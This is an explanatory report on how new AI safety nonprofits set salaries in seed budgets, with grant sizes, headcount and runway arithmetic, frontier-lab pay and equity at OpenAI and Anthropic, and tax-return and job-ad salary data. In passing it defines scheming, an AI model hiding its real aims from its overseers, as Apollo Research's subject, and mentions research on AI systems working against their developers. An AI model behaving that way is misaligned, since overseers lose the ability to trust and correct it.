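# Salaries in the seed budgets of AI safety organizations, compared with pay at frontier AI labs

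## What is a seed budget, and what do salaries do to it?

An AI safety organization works mainly on reducing the risks from advanced AI and is not part of an AI company. Most are nonprofits. Some run experiments on AI models, some write policy proposals and some train newcomers to the field. FAR.AI, which started in 2022, does technical research on safety problems and also runs workshops and fellowships, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

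Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They recruit machine learning researchers and software engineers. AI safety organizations want to hire many of the same people, but the labs pay much more. Founders of a new AI safety organization face this pay gap when they set salaries in their first budget. Their grant is a fixed sum, so higher salaries mean fewer people or fewer months of work.

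A seed budget is the founders' plan for spending a seed grant, the first substantial grant that lets a new organization hire staff. Sometimes a smaller pre-seed grant comes first, to test the idea. Philanthropists usually provide the money, because a new nonprofit rarely has anything to sell.

### Where the first grant comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and gives far more than any other funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409m and those of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, at $60m. The Bulletin's compilers describe many of its numbers as best guesses. Coefficient Giving has mostly found its grantees through its own research, but in September 2026 it opened a call for founders, offering $200,000 to $2m at the pre-seed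 stage and $2m to $20m at the seed stage.

Other funders give smaller grants. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, gives seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for six to twelve months and decides in about four weeks. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. Halcyon Futures, an incubator, gives nonprofits up to $3m. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended 88 grants in 2025 worth about $34m, an average of roughly $390,000. Manifund is a website where anyone can publicly post a funding proposal. Some of the money there comes from regrantors, people who each have a budget to grant at their own discretion.

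Seed grants vary widely in size. BlueDot's smallest, $20,000, is a thousandth of Coefficient Giving's largest and would not pay one researcher for a year.

Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, launched on a grant of only $142,000. Its founders had proposed a six-month project on Manifund in 2023, with no other funding secured. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, and the merger led to a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever in AI safety according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund uses the story to show what its early grants achieved, so the outcome is hardly typical.

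Coefficient Giving also expects a seed grantee to have a legal entity that can receive the money, either its own or a fiscal sponsor's. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that takes in grants for a new project and usually handles its payroll and accounts, in return for a percentage. Ashgro was the fiscal sponsor for Timaeus.

### What goes into the budget

Staff is normally the largest item in a seed budget. The rest covers compute (rented processors, or payments to AI companies for access to their models), office space, travel, software, the fiscal sponsor's fee and, if the founder is careful, a reserve for unexpected costs.

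Proposals on Manifund are public, so readers can see the budgets of two young AI safety organizations. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to cover eight months in 2024. Lyptus Research, a group of three in Sydney, measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, it asked for $100,000 in 2026 to keep the team together for two months while its founder prepared applications for more funding. The table counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time employees count as one.

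| | Timaeus, 8 months | Lyptus Research, 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $500,000 (5.2 FTE) | $50,000 (3 people) |
| Back pay to the founder | none | $20,000 |
| Compute, model access, software | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| Travel and retreats | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee and buffer | $85,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $670,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff share, without back pay | 75% | 50% |

Neither budget has a line for an office. Timaeus had already raised $800,000 since October 2023 and Lyptus had received $73,000 in two grants, so neither budget was for a first grant. Both budgets are also requests, and the amount granted can be very different. Timaeus received $80,680 of the $670,000 it requested, dropped some of the planned work and continued on grants from other funders.

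The back pay at Lyptus Research is for its founder, Sean Peters, who overspent the earlier grants and did not receive his full pay between February and mid-April 2026. Joel Becker, the regrantor who had backed him, wrote that Peters had used his own savings to fund the project. An organization in that position is informally borrowing from its founder, and its published costs look lower than they were until the founder asks for the money back.

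### The vocabulary of pay

Base salary is fixed yearly cash pay, before any bonus. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. It usually vests over time, which means the employee comes to own it in portions and normally loses any unvested portion by leaving. Total compensation is base salary plus bonus plus the yearly value of equity.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab has a base salary of $300,000, a $50,000 bonus, and shares worth $600,000 that vest evenly over four years. The equity comes to $150,000 a year, which brings total compensation to $500,000. An engineer who quits after one year forfeits the remaining $450,000 in shares. This engineer's total compensation is $300,000 more than a nonprofit salary of $200,000, but comparing base salaries alone would show a gap of only $100,000.

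A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot offer shares to close any of this gap. A share is a claim on an organization's profits and on the assets left when it closes. US law forbids a charity to pass its profits to insiders and requires those remaining assets to go to another charitable purpose. A nonprofit can pay bonuses, but only out of the same grants that pay its salaries.

Founders who want to offer equity have to set up a company. Coefficient Giving will consider funding a public-benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It does not expect to fund other kinds of for-profit, and it warns that grants to for-profits take longer. Shares in a company that exists to reduce catastrophic risk may never be worth much.

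Founders and funders often argue about salaries in terms of lean pay and market-rate pay. Lean pay is deliberately set below what the person could earn in industry. Market-rate pay matches what other employers would offer the same person, but the term means little unless the comparison employers are specified. A machine learning engineer's pay could be compared with salaries at a university, a software firm or OpenAI, and each would give a different figure. Outsiders can check some salaries at US nonprofits on Form 990, the public annual tax return that lists the pay of officers and the best-paid staff.

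Employers also pay for payroll taxes, benefits and insurance on top of salaries. The loaded cost of an employee is the total the employer spends on them in a year, including salary, and the loading factor is that total divided by the salary. With a loading factor of 1.25, someone with a $200,000 salary costs $250,000 a year.

Runway, finally, is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it has.

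### The arithmetic

From these terms a founder can work out how many people a grant will support:

headcount = (grant − non-staff costs) ÷ (salary × loading factor × years)

Suppose a new organization receives $2m for 18 months, sets aside $300,000 for everything except staff, and spends 1.25 times each person's salary to employ them (its loading factor). These figures are assumptions, although a $2m grant would be at the bottom of Coefficient Giving's seed range. At a salary of $150,000, one person costs $187,500 a year, or $281,250 over the 18 months, so the remaining $1.7m pays for about six people.

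The same sum can be turned round. If the founders need a team of a certain size, they can ask how long the money will last:

runway in months = 12 × (grant − non-staff costs) ÷ (headcount × salary × loading factor)

The last column below does this for a team of four.

| Base salary | Loaded cost per person per year | People for 18 months | Runway with four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $187,500 | 6.0 | 27 months |
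| $250,000 | $312,500 | 3.6 | 16 months |
| $500,000 | $625,000 | 1.8 | 8 months |

In the runway column, the $300,000 is a fixed total, however long the organization lasts. If those costs instead run at $16,667 a month, as the original plan implies, the three runways become 25, 17 and 9 months. The difference is small because salaries make up most of the spending. With the fixed total, a team of four lasts exactly 18 months if the average salary is about $227,000.

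The grant can be measured in person-months, and at $250,000 it pays for 65. Four people working for the whole grant would need 72. But new organizations seldom hire everyone on the first day, and if two people start immediately and two more start six months later, they use only 60. The formula therefore understates how large a team can be by the end of the grant, though a larger team also means a higher monthly bill just when the money is running out.

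An organization can also pay unequal salaries. One person at $500,000 costs $937,500 over the 18 months, and the remaining $762,500 pays for 2.7 people at $150,000. The budget then covers 3.7 people, compared with 6 if everyone earned $150,000.

Waiting for funders' decisions also uses up runway. According to Manifund, some of Coefficient Giving's open programs promise decisions within three months. A team with eight months of money and a funder that slow would have to apply for its next grant by the fifth month, with very little to show for the first grant. Coefficient Giving does tell founders in its new program that they can apply again as early as three months in if the work is going well.

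### Are the assumptions realistic?

A loading factor of 1.25 is the low end of a common American rule of thumb. The US Small Business Administration's *How Much Does an Employee Cost You?* puts the cost of an employee at 1.25 to 1.4 times salary. The average for private industry was slightly higher in March 2026, when employers spent $46.60 per hour worked, including $32.60 in wages, a ratio of 1.43 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation*, 2026). But 1.43 is too high for this purpose, because the Bureau counts paid leave as a benefit, while a yearly salary already includes it.

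Both numbers are for ordinary jobs, and the SBA's example uses a salary of $35,000. The factor should fall as pay rises, because health insurance costs an employer about as much for a researcher on $500,000 as for one on $150,000, and the Social Security tax, which makes up most of the 7.65% payroll tax, stops above a yearly wage cap. A factor of 1.25 at $500,000 would mean spending $125,000 a year on one person's taxes and benefits, which seems like a lot. With a factor of 1.1, the organization could afford 2.1 people at that salary instead of 1.8. At $150,000, a generous factor of 1.4 would cut the team from 6 people to 5.4. The ranking of the three salaries doesn't change, but the gap between them narrows slightly.

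Neither of the two Manifund budgets separates salaries from taxes and benefits, so we can't calculate the factor from them, but we can check whether 1.25 is plausible. Timaeus budgeted $500,000 for 5.2 FTE over eight months, or about $144,000 per person per year. If that includes taxes and benefits, dividing by 1.25 gives an average salary of $115,000. This is within the $70,000 to $140,000 range that Timaeus advertised for jobs starting in April 2025, but so are the averages implied by factors of 1.1 and 1.4. At Lyptus Research, the three staff cost $100,000 each per year, including superannuation (Australia's compulsory pension contribution) and workers' compensation insurance. A factor of 1.25 would mean salaries of about $80,000, but an Australian employer's extra costs differ from an American one's.

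The assumption about non-staff costs looks weaker. In the worked example, staff take 85% of the grant. Timaeus planned on 75%, and Lyptus on 50%, or 70% counting the back pay. Timaeus budgeted about $10,600 a month for compute and travel, or $191,000 over 18 months. A fiscal sponsor's fee at the 5% that Lyptus pays would take another $100,000 of a $2m grant. Together these would use $291,000 of the $300,000 available for non-staff costs, leaving $9,000 for everything else, including office space and savings.

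Some kinds of research push the staff share lower still. When Becker urged Peters to ask for more, Peters drafted two six-month budgets, of $300,000 and $600,000. Salaries make up between a third and just over half of the smaller one, depending on how much of its combined "salary + compute" line is pay. The larger one adds a senior researcher but triples the money for model access and for outside experts, so salaries fall to between 29% and 39% of the items he listed, which add up to $560,000. Peters wanted to pit AI agents against professional red teams, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses, and two of these professionals cost around $30,000 a week. The table above counts them as a non-staff cost, although most of that money goes to paying people.

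If the organization in the worked example needed a quarter of its grant for non-staff costs, as Timaeus did, it could employ 5.3 people at $150,000, 3.2 at $250,000 or 1.6 at $500,000. If it needed half, the numbers would be 3.6, 2.1 and 1.1.

Dividing an organization's whole budget by its headcount overstates pay. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI, planned to spend $4.1m in 2026 on 12.93 FTE, or $5.1m on 16.02, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Both come to nearly $320,000 per person, but that includes program costs and overhead as well as staff. In the worked example, the same division gives $221,000 per person per year, although everyone earns $150,000.

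Forethought also had to choose between more people and more months, on a larger scale. It already had money to run the smaller team until mid-December 2026. Keeping that team going until June 2027 would take another $2.4m, or $3.9m with the larger team. The extra $1.5m would pay for about three more people, or for a little over four more months of the smaller team at its 2026 rate of spending.

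## How much do frontier labs pay, and in what form?

The worked example stopped at a salary of $500,000, roughly half what a mid-level researcher at OpenAI earns if equity counts at face value. But in the accounts of Anthropic and of OpenAI's London office, cash makes up only about a third of staff costs. The rest is equity, which employees of a private company can seldom sell. The pay gap with a nonprofit therefore depends mostly on what that equity is worth.

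### From postdoc to superstar

The widest comparison of researchers' pay is *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn roughly $1m a year and that a few "superstars" earn over $30m. It estimates that postdocs, who work on temporary university contracts, earn around $50,000 and that tenure-track professors earn more.

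Epoch AI took postdoc pay from National Science Foundation data and professors' pay from the 2024 Taulbee survey of computer scientists. For lab researchers it used Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, and looked only at OpenAI researchers on grades L4 and L5. For superstars it relied on news reports. Epoch AI calls all of these ballpark figures. The superstar estimate is the least reliable, because journalists write about the largest offers. The million-dollar figure covers only one company.

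Epoch AI attributes the spread to the "superstar effect", an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. A small difference in ability turns into a large difference in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. Actors meet the first condition, but truck drivers don't. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for the job, compared with 1.4 times for a truck driver.

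According to Epoch AI, AI researchers meet both conditions. One improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users. And a lab's computing power limits how many experiments it can run, so extra researchers are a poor substitute for better ones. In Epoch AI's example, a lab has room for ten large experiments. A superstar gets useful results from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two.

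Epoch AI also lists other reasons for high pay. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, many manage teams, and labs that believe they are in a race will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Epoch AI has no good measure of researcher quality, so it can't work out how much of the pay gap each cause explains. If the superstar effect explains much of it, someone who earns a tenth of a superstar's pay may be only slightly less able, which would help employers that can't afford superstars.

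### OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5m per employee that year. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI sets new record for highest employee pay in tech startup history*, puts the workforce at around 4,000 and the cost of the stock at 46% of expected revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13bn, according to a Financial Times figure repeated in Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Forty-six percent of that is about $6bn, or $1.5m for each of 4,000 employees, which matches the Journal's average.

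The Journal also compared OpenAI with 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* quotes the Journal's finding that $1.5m is "about 34 times the average employee compensation" at those companies. That implies an average of about $44,000, far too low for total pay at such companies, so the comparison is presumably with stock pay alone.

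The $1.5m is an accounting cost that excludes salaries and cash bonuses. A company normally estimates an award's value on the grant date, then spreads that cost over the years the employee must work to earn it. The average covers managers and office staff as well as researchers, though probably not cleaners and guards, whom OpenAI hires through contractors, as Antena 3 points out.

OpenAI's UK subsidiary has to publish accounts, and these separate cash from shares. It employed 110 people on average in 2025, at a total cost of £258m, or about £2.3m each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Világgazdaság gives the breakdown:

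| OpenAI UK, 2025 | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | £87.4m | £795,000 |
| Share-based pay | £167.8m | £1,525,000 |
| Pensions and other benefits | £2.8m | £25,000 |

At $1.33 to the pound, wages come to about $1.06m per person and shares to $2.03m. The London share figure is about a third higher than the company-wide $1.5m. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* treats the two as matching, but the London figure is in pounds and the company-wide one is in dollars. The average cost per employee in London rose 109% in a year, while the number of staff doubled from 55.

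London may have a higher proportion of researchers than the rest of OpenAI. The Guardian, which Xataka cites, noted that the biggest packages go to people who build the leading models. The office also has sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, who presumably earn much less. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that a company could hire three or four equally good software engineers in Europe for the cost of one in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's London payroll doesn't look cheap, whether or not he is right about ordinary engineers.

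### Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026 and began trading in November, so it had to publish figures it had kept private. Its staff cost $1.711bn from July to September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. About $1.1bn of that was stock-based compensation. With 5,300 employees, the total is about $323,000 per person for the quarter, or $1.29m at a yearly rate.

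Subtracting the stock leaves about $611m for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, or $461,000 per employee per year. That figure overstates what people receive because it includes benefits and payroll taxes. If those add 10% to 25% to cash pay, average cash pay is between $370,000 and $420,000. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* points out that the 5,300 is the headcount at the end of the quarter. Anthropic was growing fast and probably had fewer employees on average, so the cost per person was somewhat higher.

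The stock works out at about $830,000 per employee per year, a figure that omits most of Anthropic's recent awards. Anthropic's staff hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once the holder has met certain conditions. Most of the RSUs required both four years of service and a stock exchange listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had recorded no cost for its RSUs because the listing was not yet probable enough, and it planned to start recording it in the quarter when the listing took place.

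*Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that Anthropic expected to record $8.2bn of the missing cost on the day of the listing and another $24.1bn over about two years. Divided among 5,300 employees, the $24.1bn alone is $4.5m each, so the $830,000 considerably underestimates the yearly equity that Anthropic was awarding by 2026.

Executives' pay offers a rare look at base salaries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a salary of $654,167 in 2025, out of a package worth $17.96m, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had a higher salary, $706,250, but his total was only $720,250 because the prospectus counts equity in the year it is awarded, and he received none in 2025. In 2024 he received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. At the listing price of $83, that whole grant would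 be worth more than $1.1bn before tax.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta receive publicly traded shares, which they can normally sell soon after they vest. A dollar of this equity is therefore worth more to an employee than a dollar of equity at a private lab. Company-wide average pay is a poor guide to what researchers earn. At Meta, for example, most of the roughly 67,000 employees don't build AI models.

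Meta's pay became famous in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered senior researchers and executives at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1bn, according to Singh, who cites the Journal's reporting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that his staff were getting offers with $100m bonuses and that nobody had accepted so far. More than 20 OpenAI employees eventually moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. The terms they accepted are mostly unknown.

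In August 2025, OpenAI responded with one-time bonuses for some research and engineering staff, worth millions of dollars in some cases. It also told investors that it expected its stock-based compensation to grow by about $3bn a year through 2030, which would take it from a base of $6bn to about $21bn.

### Averages, medians and headline offers

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 98 earn $1m a year and two earn $30m. The median pay is $1m, but the two highest earners raise the average to $1.58m.

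A few very highly paid people can raise the average more in a small office. If ten of OpenAI's 110 people in London had cost £10m each, they would account for £100m of the £258m total, and the other hundred would average £1.6m instead of £2.3m. Including sales and office staff lowers the average. OpenAI's $1.5m average is probably more than a typical employee gets in equity, but it could be more or less than a typical researcher gets.

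A headline offer describes one person, often someone unusual, and usually covers several years. A $100m package that vests over four years is worth $25m a year. A declined package is evidence of what a lab would have paid that person, but it isn't data on actual pay.

Some large figures describe accumulated equity rather than yearly pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculated that Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs were worth $232.5bn at the listing price, or an average of nearly $44m per employee. This equity was awarded over several years, and much of it has not vested. Early employees hold far more of it than people who joined last summer. The calculation also ignores the average of $2.91 per share that option holders must pay, but deducting that only lowers the figure to about $43m per employee.

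### What is a share worth before anyone can sell it?

According to Anthropic's filing, the company gave Amodei 1,717,000 RSUs in June 2025 and valued them at $9.26m, or $5.39 each. The table uses prices from the filing to follow a $100,000 award made on the same day until the listing.

| Date | Price per share | Value of the award |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, the grant | $5.39 | $100,000 |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $327,000 |
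| April 2026, sale organized by Anthropic | $25.91 | $480,000 |
| November 2026, listing price | $83.00 | $1.54m |
| November 2026, first trade | $111.50 | $2.07m |

The accounts would record this award as a $100,000 cost throughout. An employee who counted it at face value in June 2025 would have underestimated it by a factor of fifteen, though there were good reasons then to value it even lower.

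The most important reason was that staff could rarely sell. In June 2025 Anthropic bought back shares from current and former employees, but only from people with at least two years of service. They could sell at most 20% of their shares, up to $2m per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone with $20m in shares could therefore sell only a tenth of them. Most RSUs would also never have become shares without a listing.

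In a larger sale organized by Anthropic in April 2026, holders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66bn. They received less than a third of the price at which Anthropic listed seven months later. Selling was still sensible for someone whose savings and salary both depended on one company. Sales remained restricted after the listing. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic published its 2026 results, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Taxes and the cost of exercising options reduce the proceeds further.

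In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6bn of shares at a price that valued the company at $500bn, and by March 2026 investors valued it at $852bn, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. But Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year, so employees can still sell shares only when the company arranges it.

Job candidates have to judge how much to discount private shares. If a mid-level OpenAI researcher earns $1m and about a third of it is cash, as in London, the cash comes to about $340,000. The gap with a nonprofit salary of $200,000 is then $140,000 for a candidate who counts the shares as worthless, $470,000 for one who counts them at half their face value, and $800,000 for one who counts them in full. After Anthropic's listing, candidates will probably find it harder to count lab shares as worthless, though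 its success doesn't guarantee that other labs will succeed.

### Do safety roles pay differently?

In December 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was hiring a Head of Preparedness, a senior role that deals with the risks from increasingly capable models. Singh reports the pay for the job, which Altman described as stressful, as $555,000 a year plus equity. That salary is close to Amodei's at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman's own salary is $76,000, less than a seventh as much, and that he has no equity.

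Average wages in the London accounts were about $1.06m, nearly twice what OpenAI offered in cash for a senior role in the United States and well above the salaries of Anthropic's top executives. The London wage bill probably includes large bonuses as well as base salaries.

One senior post can't show whether labs pay safety researchers less than their colleagues. A lab that hires machine learning researchers for both kinds of work has reason to pay them similarly, since an underpaid safety researcher could ask to change teams. Pay may differ at the very top. If Epoch AI is right, the largest packages go to people whose ideas improve a product for a billion users, and safety research does this less directly. The salary in a job advertisement that offers $555,000 "plus equity" may be less than half of the package. US visa filings, another common source of data on lab pay, list salary but not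 equity.

### Does Anthropic pay less than OpenAI?

Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for safety, and people who care about its mission may accept lower pay. But there are fewer such people, and competition for them could push pay up instead.

The stock-based compensation figures don't establish that Anthropic pays less than OpenAI, because Anthropic's figure excludes RSUs. That figure was $1.2bn in 2025, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and grew quickly afterwards, so the average for 2025 was at most about $1.28m per employee and probably much lower, compared with $1.5m at OpenAI. Anyone who joined Anthropic in mid-2025 has also done extremely well financially since then, whatever their initial offer.

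The two companies' averages don't compare pay for the same job. That comparison would need offers for matching roles at the same grade and date, with equity valued in the same way. Anthropic told investors that competition for qualified staff was exceptionally intense and had recently become much more so, which doesn't suggest that it can pay far below its rivals.

Anthropic worries about attracting people who mainly want to get rich. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate, speaking anonymously, said he answered that he would not be happy.

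### The main figures

The per-employee figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are means across all staff, including people who do no research.

| Who | Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, grades L4–L5 (Epoch AI) | about $1m a year | May 2026 | Total compensation, self-reported |
| Superstar researchers (Epoch AI) | over $30m a year | May 2026 | Total compensation, from news reports |
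| OpenAI, all staff (Singh) | $1.5m | 2025 | Equity only, as an accounting cost |
| OpenAI UK, all staff (Világgazdaság) | £795,000 | 2025 | Wages, probably with bonuses |
| OpenAI UK, all staff (Világgazdaság) | £1.53m | 2025 | Equity only, as an accounting cost |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness (Singh) | $555,000 | December 2025 | Yearly pay offered, without equity |
| Anthropic, all staff (TechRadar) | $461,000 | July–September 2026, yearly rate | Salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes |
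| Anthropic, all staff (TechRadar) | $830,000 | July–September 2026, yearly rate | Equity as an accounting cost, without RSUs |
| Anthropic, chief executive (Financial Express) | $654,167 | 2025 | Base salary |
| Meta, offers to rivals' senior staff (Singh) | hundreds of millions of dollars | 2025 | Whole packages offered, not yearly pay |

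## What do AI safety organizations pay?

Some AI safety organizations pay several times as much as others for similar work. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI models could be when they act on their own, advertised research jobs in June 2026 with base salaries of up to $503,116 (METR, 2026). FAR.AI, which is about as old and as large and also has an office in Berkeley, offered senior engineers at most $250,000. Timaeus's advertised pay for 2025 was at most $140,000.

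Most of the evidence comes from US tax returns and job advertisements. Tax returns show what people earned, but they appear a year or more late and cover only the best-paid staff. Advertisements are current, but they give wide salary ranges, and an employer may hire most people near the bottom of the range.

### What the tax returns show

Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a fellowship program that trains new AI safety researchers. When MATS reviewed its own salaries, Kidd looked up what similar employers paid (Kidd, 2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*). He scraped pay data from Form 990 tax returns on Nonprofit Explorer, the news organization ProPublica's public archive. The data cover 2019 to 2023 and include AI safety organizations and many organizations from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

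The salaries seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people cluster around a peak and a few earn far more. The peak, or mode, was about $178,000 in 2023. The median of a lognormal distribution is always higher than its mode, so more than half of the people in the data probably earned over $178,000.

Kidd left out OpenAI's nonprofit because he did not consider it an AI safety nonprofit. He included Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, although its best-paid staff probably worked for a separate company that does not file a Form 990. The $178,000 figure therefore covers grantmakers and people who work on other causes as well as researchers.

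The form also leaves out most people who earn less than $100,000. Kidd thinks this hardly affects the yearly medians, and his data supports this. If many people earned just under $100,000, he should also have found many earning just above it, but the most common salaries in his data are far higher.

The limit on how many employees a nonprofit must name probably matters more. Apart from its officers and senior managers, it has to name only its five best-paid employees, so one with 30 researchers on $150,000 each would name five of them. Kidd's data therefore describe the top of the pay scale at all but the smallest organizations, and the typical researcher probably earned less than the people in the data.

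Two returns show the pattern, each listing exactly five employees who are not officers or directors. One is from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups, and the other is from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. The site Lucidodata republishes the figures in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

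| Role | BERI, 2023 | Center for AI Safety, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director | not listed | $321,000 |
| Best-paid policy employee | $205,000 | $213,000 |
| Engineers | $182,000 and $151,000 | $192,000, $153,000 and $144,000 |
| Program or project managers | $155,000 and $143,000 | $164,000 |

The two BERI managers were the co-directors of MATS. BERI employed them, so their pay was in BERI's return rather than one for MATS. Other young projects with a fiscal sponsor are just as hard to find, so a search of the returns for founders' first-year salaries will mostly turn up older organizations.

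At both nonprofits, the best-paid policy employee earned more than any of the engineers listed. Those employees may have been more senior, but a new policy organization probably shouldn't expect to pay its staff much less than a technical one would.

Kidd also found that organizations of similar size paid very different amounts for equivalent jobs. His example was FAR.AI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers. He suspects that the main reason was how much money each organization had raised, and that inconsistent pay policies may have contributed, but he didn't test either explanation.

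These figures are out of date. The top salary at the Center for AI Safety rose 45% between 2023 and 2024, from $221,000 to $321,000, and advertised salaries have since risen well above those Kidd found.

### Advertised salaries

In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety was offering $200,000 to $250,000 for a senior research scientist and $170,000 to $230,000 for a senior research engineer, according to the job site Jobera (2026). FAR.AI's advertisement, *Senior Research Engineer*, listed $150,000 to $250,000, and possibly more for exceptional candidates.

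Apollo Research, in London, studies scheming, in which an AI model hides its real aims from the people who oversee it. Its job ad *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* offered £100,000 to £200,000 plus equity. Apollo Research can offer equity because it is a company, and it describes itself as a "mission-driven startup" in *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)* (2026).

The table puts these offers next to the pay of three organizations that were smaller or newer at the time.

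| Organization | Job | Yearly amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Berkeley | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | June 2026 | Base salary |
| Center for AI Safety, San Francisco | Senior research scientist | $200,000–$250,000 | May 2026 | Advertised salary |
| FAR.AI, Berkeley or remote | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | June 2026 | Advertised pay |
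| Apollo Research, London | Research scientist or engineer | £100,000–£200,000 (about $135,000–$270,000) | February 2026 | Salary, without equity |
| Timaeus | Jobs starting in April 2025 | $70,000–$140,000 | 2025 | Advertised pay |
| MATS | Co-directors | $143,000 and $155,000 | 2023 | Pay on BERI's tax return |
| Lyptus Research, Sydney | All three staff | about $100,000 each | 2026 | Cost to the employer, including pension contributions |

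METR pays much more than FAR.AI, and Kidd's guess about funding explains the gap better than age or size does. Both organizations date from 2022 and have between 30 and 40 staff, but METR recently secured about $71m in commitments, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, while FAR.AI announced a little over $30m. Higher pay may also be a reason for the larger funding, since an organization that plans to pay more has to ask for more money.

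The type of work may also affect pay. METR sends researchers into frontier labs to investigate incidents, and the labs most want to hire people who can do that. FAR.AI also tests frontier models, but it hires worldwide and sets pay partly by location, so the $150,000 at the bottom of its range may be for someone in a much cheaper city than Berkeley.

These differences determine how many people a founder can hire. The $2m grant in the worked example pays for 2.3 people at the midpoint of METR's range, about $394,000. It pays for 4.5 people at FAR.AI's midpoint of $200,000, and 8.6 at Timaeus's $105,000. An organization on its first grant can hardly match METR's salaries. METR's $71m would cover 35 people at its midpoint salary for about four years if it had no other expenses.

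### METR's pay range

The $503,000 figure became well known in August 2026, when Business Insider interviewed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, about the difficulty of finding researchers. Business Insider reported that METR had about 35 employees and that its job postings went up to $503,000. The exact figure, $503,116, is the top of the range for a member of technical staff and includes only base salary.

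METR said in the same posting that it might pay "much higher than this stated range" to very experienced and exceptional researchers. Its salary ranges have also risen quickly.

| Date | Job at METR | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–$450,000 |
| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |
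| August 2026 | Member of technical staff, cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 |

The bottom of METR's salary range rose by 59% between 2024 and June 2026, while the top rose by only 20%. METR seems to have moved away from low salaries more than it has begun paying very high ones to top candidates. However, the jobs differ, and the one in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* is for people who have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish. Such people can also earn a lot outside AI.

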